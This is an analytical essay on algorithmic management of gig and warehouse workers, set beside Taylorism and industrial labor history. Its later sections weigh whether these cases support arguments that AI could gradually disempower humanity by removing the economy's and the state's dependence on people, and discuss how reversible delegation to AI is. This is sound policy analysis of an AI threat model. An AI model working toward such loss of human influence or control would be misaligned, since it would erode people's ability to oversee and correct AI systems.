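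The outlook for workers' leverage is worse. In *The Ghost of Middle Management*, Vertesi and Enriquez (2025) argue that platforms removed middle managers but automated only part of their work. Workers do the rest without pay. They fill in incomplete instructions, coordinate with one another and decide when to break a rule, and they may be penalized either way. This is unfair, but it means the company depends on their judgment, as Andon Labs' café depended on baristas who knew how eggs behave in a high-speed oven. A company whose AI manager could handle such problems would depend less on its workers.

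### An unusual group of workers

Many gig workers are part-timers, and most of the platform workers in the Joint Research Centre's survey did the work only on the side. People with another income can turn down a bad offer more easily than those who depend on the job, so AI direction could be harder on full-time workers than these cases suggest. But many full-time workers have employment contracts, and some have unions. These protections, which Uber's American drivers mostly lacked, should make AI direction milder for full-time workers.

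Several of the studies found participants through unions, campaigning nonprofits or forums where workers discuss their complaints, so the average worker is probably better off than the average interviewee.

This objection is only partly right, because employees in Amazon's warehouses also work under tight control, as do many skilled people, such as the software developers in Eurofound's survey. The cases therefore show fairly well how software can weaken workers, but they are a poor guide to how much the average person would lose.

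### Taylorism as a rival precedent

Factory workers faced something similar to algorithmic management more than a century ago. Frederick W. Taylor, an American engineer, promoted "scientific management", in which managers study each job, work out the best method and require workers to follow it. If scientific management had the same effects, their cause is probably older than software.

Braverman, in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), argued that scientific management moved knowledge from workers to managers. His main example is the lathe. A machinist in Taylor's day decided how to cut each piece of metal, and Taylor counted twelve variables in that decision, including the shape of the tool, the depth of the cut and the speed. In 1880 Taylor began 26 years of experiments, which involved at least 30,000 tests and used more than 800,000 pounds of iron and steel. He condensed the results into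 a slide rule that gave the best combination for each step. His machinists then had to follow instructions based on these results instead of relying on their own experience.

Braverman found three principles in Taylor's system. Managers gather what workers know and turn it into rules. They move the planning out of the workshop, which separates "conception" (deciding what to do and how) from "execution" (doing it). They then use their monopoly on this knowledge to control every step of the work, down to the time allowed for it. This also saves money. Taylor wrote that his system would reach its full potential only when less able, and therefore cheaper, men ran almost all the machines.

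Taylor told a congressional committee that workers had neither the time nor the money to study their own jobs, and that a worker who found a quicker method would keep it secret. Yet he was certain that bricklayers had thought of his colleague Frank Gilbreth's improvements many times over the past 4,000 years. Braverman's explanation is that employers could not use knowledge that was in workers' heads.

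The customer-support tool fits this account well. Its developer used chat records that the company already had to turn the best agents' methods into suggestions for everyone else. The agents therefore couldn't withhold what they knew, as a bricklayer could from Taylor. The tool departs from Braverman's account in one way, though. Agents who had used it still worked faster when it was down, so some of the knowledge had passed to other workers as well as to management.

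The historian Daniel Nelson thinks that modern critics of Taylor, including Braverman, relied too much on Taylor's writings. In *A Mental Revolution*, Nelson (1992) reviews what happened in 181 factories where Taylor's associates introduced the system between 1901 and 1915. In a third of them, the changes caused so much controversy that nobody did time studies. At least half of the employees carried on much as before, and the work required as much skill as it had previously.

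Nelson's evidence on control is closer to Braverman's view. Foremen lost authority to higher managers, and individual workers had less discretion, particularly where time studies determined schedules or piece rates. Employers outside Taylor's circle were often cruder. In 1913 managers at the tire company Firestone sent an employee with no experience of time study to time the workers with a stopwatch for a day. He concluded that they earned too much, so the managers cut the rates, and the workers went on strike.

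A forecast of factory life based on Taylor's book would have been wrong about many of the factories that hired his own associates. For the same reason, the promises of companies that sell AI managers deserve caution, as do warnings from critics who take those promises at face value.

### What software adds to the stopwatch

Amazon's pick rate adds little to Taylorism except speed and precision. Stark and Vanden Broeck dislike the popular label "digital Taylorism", but even they classify Amazon's distribution centers as scientific management. Rani and Williams, in *From Taylorism to Algorithmic Management*, see many of today's tools as a continuation of long-standing workplace surveillance. If so, Taylor's factories and Amazon's warehouses are examples of the same practice and don't provide independent evidence about AI.

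Kellogg and colleagues contrast the reach, speed and opacity of algorithms with two older kinds of control, company rulebooks and assembly lines that set the pace of work. Platforms also get customers to do some of the supervising. Passengers rate Uber drivers but aren't their bosses, and Uber can attribute a driver's deactivation to those ratings even though it chose the cutoff. Stark and Vanden Broeck call accountability under such systems "distributed, deflected, and denied".

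The loss of the human supervisor partly continues an old trend. Taylor took power from foremen and gave it to planners, and platforms have gone further by removing the layer of managers workers could argue with. *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy* (2026) adds that algorithmic management doesn't rest on workers' consent, as Burawoy thought factory work did. That seems too strong, given the games Amazon's pickers play and the ride-hailing drivers who told Cameron they were making their own choices.

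Platforms also separate workers from one another, which may be the most important thing they add. An assembly line kept workers in place, but it also brought them together and made each stage depend on the one before. In the winter of 1936–37, workers who occupied a few General Motors plants in Flint, Michigan, stopped most of the company's car production. A few hundred Uber drivers can't do anything similar, because no driver's trip depends on another's. Platforms thus give a company much of the control of an assembly line without the bottlenecks that made strikes powerful.

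### How workers regained some power

Industrial workers took decades to recover some of what they had lost. Handloom weavers in Britain had controlled their own hours and earned good money in the late 1700s. By Acemoglu and Johnson's figures, their weekly pay fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820. The number of weavers meanwhile grew from 184,000 to 240,000.

Acemoglu and Johnson emphasize the power loom, but it can't fully explain why handloom weavers' wages fell before 1820. Britain then had only about 14,000 power looms, and the early ones were hardly faster than a handloom. Weaving was fairly easy to take up, and the weavers had few other jobs to go to. An oversupply of workers probably caused much of the fall in wages, as it has for Uber drivers.

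Cotton factory workers' real pay rose little until about 1850. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the later gains to wider voting rights, stronger unions, and new technologies, such as railways, that created new tasks for people. They warn that AI could shift power back toward employers if companies use it mainly for automation and surveillance.

Parliament also restricted employers directly. The Factory Act of 1833 banned children under nine from most textile mills, and a law of 1847 limited women and teenagers in those mills to ten hours a day. The 1833 act also provided for four inspectors, so enforcement didn't depend entirely on a child or parent taking the mill owner to court. The Dutch data protection authority plays a similar role for Uber drivers, although it fined Uber up to eight years after the conduct in question.

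Taylor's methods met political resistance too. A strike over time study at the Watertown Arsenal, a US Army weapons plant, led to the hearings at which Taylor testified, and Congress later banned stopwatch studies at the arsenals. As late as 1949, a congressman introduced a bill to prevent contracts for such studies of Navy employees (U.S. House of Representatives, *H. R. 4839*, 1949).

Private employers could hold out much longer. Kathy Burgess's chapter in Nelson's book describes Link-Belt, a manufacturer that adopted Taylor's system and spent decades replacing strikers, spying on workers and dismissing union supporters. In 1936 Louis Salmons, an electrician whose repair work took him all over the plant, began to recruit for a union, and the company soon fired him. A national union organization then paid him to continue, the owner of a nearby tavern rented the union a back room, and a federal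 labor official negotiated his return. Managers then confined him to a workbench. Employees loyal to the company collected 760 signatures for a rival union in three days, from a workforce of about 1,000, and foremen did nothing to stop them. Salmons and his allies won in the Supreme Court in January 1941.

Some of what helped Salmons is harder to find now. A scanner would have recorded his conversations as time off task, and a tavern's back room doesn't help drivers who never meet. The list of drivers' contact details that California's union law provides for is a partial substitute. At Link-Belt, labor law mattered most, since the company had defeated earlier organizers who had no labor board to turn to.

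This history makes the outlook less bleak than the recent cases alone would, but only if workers can again get governments to act and employers still need them, which AI may change. How quickly protection comes also matters. A weaver who was 20 in 1806 would have been 64 by 1850. California's drivers got their union law only five years after Proposition 22, partly because established unions and courts already existed. But the model behind Luna seems to change every few months, so even a union contract meant to restrain Luna might not keep up with the changes.

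## Whether the evidence supports gradual disempowerment arguments

Factory workers regained some power while their employers still needed them. According to the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, people could slowly lose their influence if AI removes that need. Kulveit and colleagues, who developed the idea in January 2025, argue that the loss could become permanent. They don't discuss gig work or algorithmic management, so they did not choose these cases to support their argument.

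### Why societies serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues use coffee as an example. Farmers, shippers and baristas reliably supply a customer with coffee because they want to earn a living, whether or not they care about the customer. The customer has money to buy it because somebody pays for the customer's work too.

"Gradual Disempowerment" calls an economy, a culture or a state "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want. People keep these systems aligned partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But its central claim is that much of the alignment comes from these systems' dependence on people. Firms need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse an order, and even a dictator has to keep the security forces loyal. This protection is easy to overlook because people have always had it.

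Disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are now, thanks to investments or government payments, while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food or energy because AI systems outbid them for land and fuel. Both terms describe humanity as a whole. A pay cut for Uber drivers is not an example of either, because the money goes to other people.

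The argument has six claims:

| Claim | What the cases contribute | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, but not automatically | Drivers in California got bargaining rights only after a long political fight | Fair |
| They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, and partly because they depend on human labor and thought | Companies gave way to employees they needed, and seldom to workers they could easily replace | Fair |
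| If they depend less on people, people will have less influence over them | Robotaxis may weaken drivers' leverage, but no case has reached this stage | None yet |
| Where they already reward harmful outcomes, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively | Amazon's quotas and Uber's pay system serve commercial aims with great precision | Some |
| Losses in one system spread to the others | Platforms turned money and reach into Proposition 22 | One good example, partly reversed |
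| If the systems drift away from people together, humanity will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes | Nothing | None |

The cases also qualify the claim that dependence on human labor protects people. Appen needed its Somali transcribers much as Google needed its engineers, but only the engineers had much influence. An industry's need for labor evidently doesn't give workers much influence unless they are scarce or organized. Kulveit and colleagues may therefore overstate how well dependence protects people today. If so, many workers have less influence to lose than the argument implies.

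The Amazon and Uber cases are only modest evidence that AI will make the pursuit of harmful incentives more effective. The companies' software made it cheaper to time workers and vary their pay, but employers had wanted to do both long before. The cases offer almost no evidence about culture, one of the three systems in the argument, beyond the pop-ups that promoted Proposition 22.

### Workers who are still needed

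The gradual disempowerment argument depends on people no longer being needed, but every workplace in these cases still needs them. Even strong evidence that workers face harsh treatment under algorithmic management is therefore not evidence that replacing them would make humanity lose its influence.

Good treatment of workers wouldn't refute the gradual disempowerment argument either. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by economists' simulations, in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it can do all of them. A warehouse worker could therefore have rising pay and good treatment from an AI manager for years before wages collapsed.

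Replacing drivers with robotaxis would weaken protests like the airport log-offs. Take a hypothetical airport where passengers take 50 Uber trips an hour, all with human drivers. If all the drivers log off, Uber loses 50 fares an hour. If Uber has enough robotaxis nearby for 45 of those trips, it loses only five. The drivers are as well organized as before, and the app manages them in the same way, but they have lost nine-tenths of their leverage.

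### Whether subordination leads to displacement

Subordination might still contribute to displacement, because it can leave people less able to resist it. Workers who never meet, have no union and don't know who the client is would struggle to stop a company from replacing them.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, describes a related path. People will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with autonomous AI. If the humans on these teams have little real influence but the teams still outperform people working alone, important work could drift away from human values while humans are still doing it. This path connects the cases to the larger argument most closely because it doesn't require anyone to lose a job first. The recruiters who had to justify any departure from their system's recommendation worked in roughly this kind of team.

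*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that people may lose the ability to make decisions they have delegated, and then be unable to contest those decisions. That doesn't always happen, since the customer-support agents learned from their AI tool.

Subordination can also provoke resistance. UNSW BusinessThink's *How Uber drivers revolt against algorithmic management* reports that controls such as minimum ratings can backfire by leading drivers to work together to get around them. According to Casilli, data workers in Africa, Europe and the United States have increasingly unionized. Workers who organize against unfair algorithmic management are better prepared to oppose automation that might replace them.

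The other possible link between algorithmic management and gradual disempowerment is that recorded work can help to train a worker's replacement, but there is little evidence so far of jobs lost this way.

History gives good reasons to treat subordination and displacement as separate. Power looms replaced Britain's handloom weavers without directing them first. Assembly-line workers worked for decades at a pace set by machines, and many kept their jobs. Cheap labor, like that at the textile factory in Karur, can even delay automation. A company that wants to cut costs may pursue closer control and automation at the same time, so finding both wouldn't show that one caused the other.

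### Workers' share of income

National income figures are a better place to look for displacement than a warehouse. Kulveit and colleagues write that labor's share of American GDP has stayed around 60% for over a century, and they expect it to fall toward zero if AI takes over. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' wages and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). This puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

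The 49.6% and 60% figures differ mainly in whose earnings they count, so the gap does not mean that workers have lost ten percentage points since the paper came out. The 49.6% covers only employees. The 60% comes from the Penn World Table, a database for comparing economies, which also estimates how much self-employed people earn from their labor. One figure is a share of gross domestic income and the other a share of GDP, but the two totals should in theory be equal.

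Suppose an economy has a total income of $100. Employees get $50, self-employed people get $10, and the remaining $40 goes to profits, rent and so on. Of the $10, $7 is pay for work and $3 is a return on cars and tools. Employees' share is then 50%, and labor's share, which includes the $7, is 57%. If a company turns employees who earn $5 into contractors who earn the same $5 for their labor, employees' share falls to 45% and labor's share stays at 57%. American Uber drivers are contractors, so the 49.6% leaves out their earnings.

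Labor's share of income in nonfarm business fell from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026, according to Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. Both figures come from the same series, so the comparison is fair. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports that the official figure has since reached a record low. A fall this large makes it harder to call labor's share stable.

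AI can't explain most of the decline in labor's share of US national income. In a November speech covered in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), the Federal Reserve's Barr said the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, long before companies could buy anything like today's AI.

A fall in labor's share of income doesn't necessarily mean lower pay either, since profits may grow faster than wages. Nor does it show that companies need fewer people, because the share can also fall when they need just as many but can pay them less. Phillips reports that labor's bargaining position has worsened markedly in the last half-decade, which would fit the weak leverage in the cases. International Business Times reported that weekly unemployment claims had dropped to their lowest level in decades. That would be surprising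 if AI were already causing mass layoffs, although companies can also replace people slowly by hiring fewer of them.

Labor's share also doesn't show who benefits from the rest. If it fell to 20%, the other 80% might go to human shareholders or to AI operations that benefit nobody. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labor's and capital's.

### From the economy to the state

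Proposition 22 is a clear example of companies using economic power to change the law, but it mostly confirms what was already well known. Kulveit and colleagues themselves point out that the tobacco industry influenced governments for decades without AI.

The more distinctive prediction in gradual disempowerment arguments is that governments will stop needing their citizens. The comparison is to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing people's work. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing AI use, develops the comparison and argues that governments funded by such taxes would lose their reason to look after citizens, and should therefore pass the taxes before this happens.

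The paper exaggerates in stating that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, whose governments have spent a good deal of oil money on their citizens. But citizens who receive generous payments and have little say over their government are a fair example of relative disempowerment. Norway, a more hopeful example, has stayed democratic with its oil wealth, probably because its democracy was well established before it found the oil. None of the cases tests this part of the argument, since California and the Netherlands still depend on people's work and taxes.

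The cases show that workers who lose economic power can still win politically. California's drivers got a union law, and Dutch courts ruled against Uber. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, similarly argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues reply, in effect, that elections might continue but matter less, because politicians would rely on AI to draft laws and tell them what the law is.

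California's drivers also had help from an established union funded by working members. If AI replaced those members, the union would lose much of its income when people most needed its help. The legal victories are good evidence that people can push back while they still earn wages, but people may not be able to repeat them once those wages are gone.

Such victories could even speed up displacement. Employers of humans have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions and meet safety standards, and Kulveit and colleagues note that AI comes with few equivalent costs. If California's drivers negotiate higher pay, Uber will have another reason to buy robotaxis, though this isn't a good argument for keeping drivers' pay low.

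### Whether people could reverse it

The right to take a task back from AI isn't enough to make delegation reversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) asks whether people could take the task back in practice. An organization may have the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off, but no workable way to do the job without it.

The rules that govern management software have proved fairly reversible, but the delegation of management to software has been more durable. California's drivers won a law allowing them to unionize despite Proposition 22. None of their legal victories made Uber bring back human dispatchers, though, and the company probably couldn't run its present business with them.

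Some dependence would be easy to undo. A cash box and permission to use it would have let Andon Market's employee sell the two mugs while Luna was offline. A hospital or a power grid would need a backup system, people who still know how to do the work, and regular practice at switching over.

That knowledge may be hard to keep. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns that companies that use AI in place of junior staff also stop training the experts they will need later. Falling employment among young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI could be an early sign of this, although those people may be learning other skills elsewhere.

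### Does everyone lose power, or only most people?

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of admittedly rough notes, accepts that human labor may lose its value and that governments may then have less reason to serve citizens. But it argues that the income would go to the owners of capital, who would be human. On this view, a small group would become extremely powerful, which is bad but would not disempower humanity as a whole. The notes' rough guess is that, if developers solve the problem of making AI do what people want, the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

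The cases fit this view better than they fit the original argument. Almost all of them involve authority by proxy, so what workers lost went mainly to companies, their owners and sometimes their customers, not to the software.

In an online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, a critic made the same objection and asked for a concrete story in which shareholders lose out too. A co-author replied that shareholders have little idea what their companies are doing, and that many chief executives don't understand most of it either. The critic answered that companies still act largely in shareholders' interests. Andon Labs's experience gives each side some support, since the company apparently took weeks to notice how lenient its agent was but could then step in.

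Ownership may not be enough to keep power over the long run. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position. Matthew Barnett, commenting on a repost of their paper, argues from the same example that a peaceful loss of human power might also be acceptable, since few people think the aristocracy's decline was bad. But the aristocrats' power went to other people, so the comparison is reassuring only to someone who thinks that AI systems' interests matter as well, or that AI systems would look after ours.

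As a possible remedy, *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* suggests that the state could give everyone money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then depend less on the state, because their income wouldn't require the government to renew its support every year. They would still need the government to enforce their property rights.

### Would people let it happen?

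Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes gradual scenarios for treating society as passive. The scenarios include feedback that speeds up disempowerment, such as companies using their profits to win favorable laws, but leave out feedback that slows it. People form their own views of a technology, organize against it and elect governments that restrict it. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Countries also have different laws and institutions, so Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds and doubts that a single process would disempower everyone.

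Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which people's anticipation of very advanced AI produces a reaction strong enough to redirect its development. The reaction could come before the technology and might prevent it.

The cases support much of this. Meta's employees objected to the recording of their work while the recording was still going on, and drivers won different rights in California, Massachusetts and Europe. But the historical examples are less encouraging than they look. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that people could still end up disempowered. Hollywood's writers and actors did better, but studios still needed them, so their success doesn't show what people could achieve if nobody needed them.

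The criticism is also a little unfair. Kulveit and colleagues expect some resistance, but think that competition between companies and countries will put those who resist at a disadvantage, and that governments could use AI to predict and suppress protests. They also propose interventions, such as limits on what AI systems can own and requirements for human oversight.

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* suggests that because the process is gradual, people will have time to understand it and respond. But they have the most leverage early on, when the harm is hardest to see. By 1820, Britain's weavers had a clear grievance but much less bargaining power than in 1806.

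Few writers on either side have used gig work as evidence. Cameron comes closest in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, describing the gig economy as a microcosm of broader economic changes and connecting Uber to debates about AI and control, but not to humanity's loss of influence. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, models a path on which AI displaces human labor and people then lose autonomy. Chin's historical precedent is the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when trading algorithms helped wipe almost $1 trillion off the American stock market before prices recovered, all in less than half an hour. The crash shows that a technology that spread over years can fail in minutes, but Chin acknowledges that nobody lost their autonomy in it. Uber's drivers and Amazon's pickers still have their jobs, but they are a better precedent for the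 loss of autonomy because they have lost some of their own.
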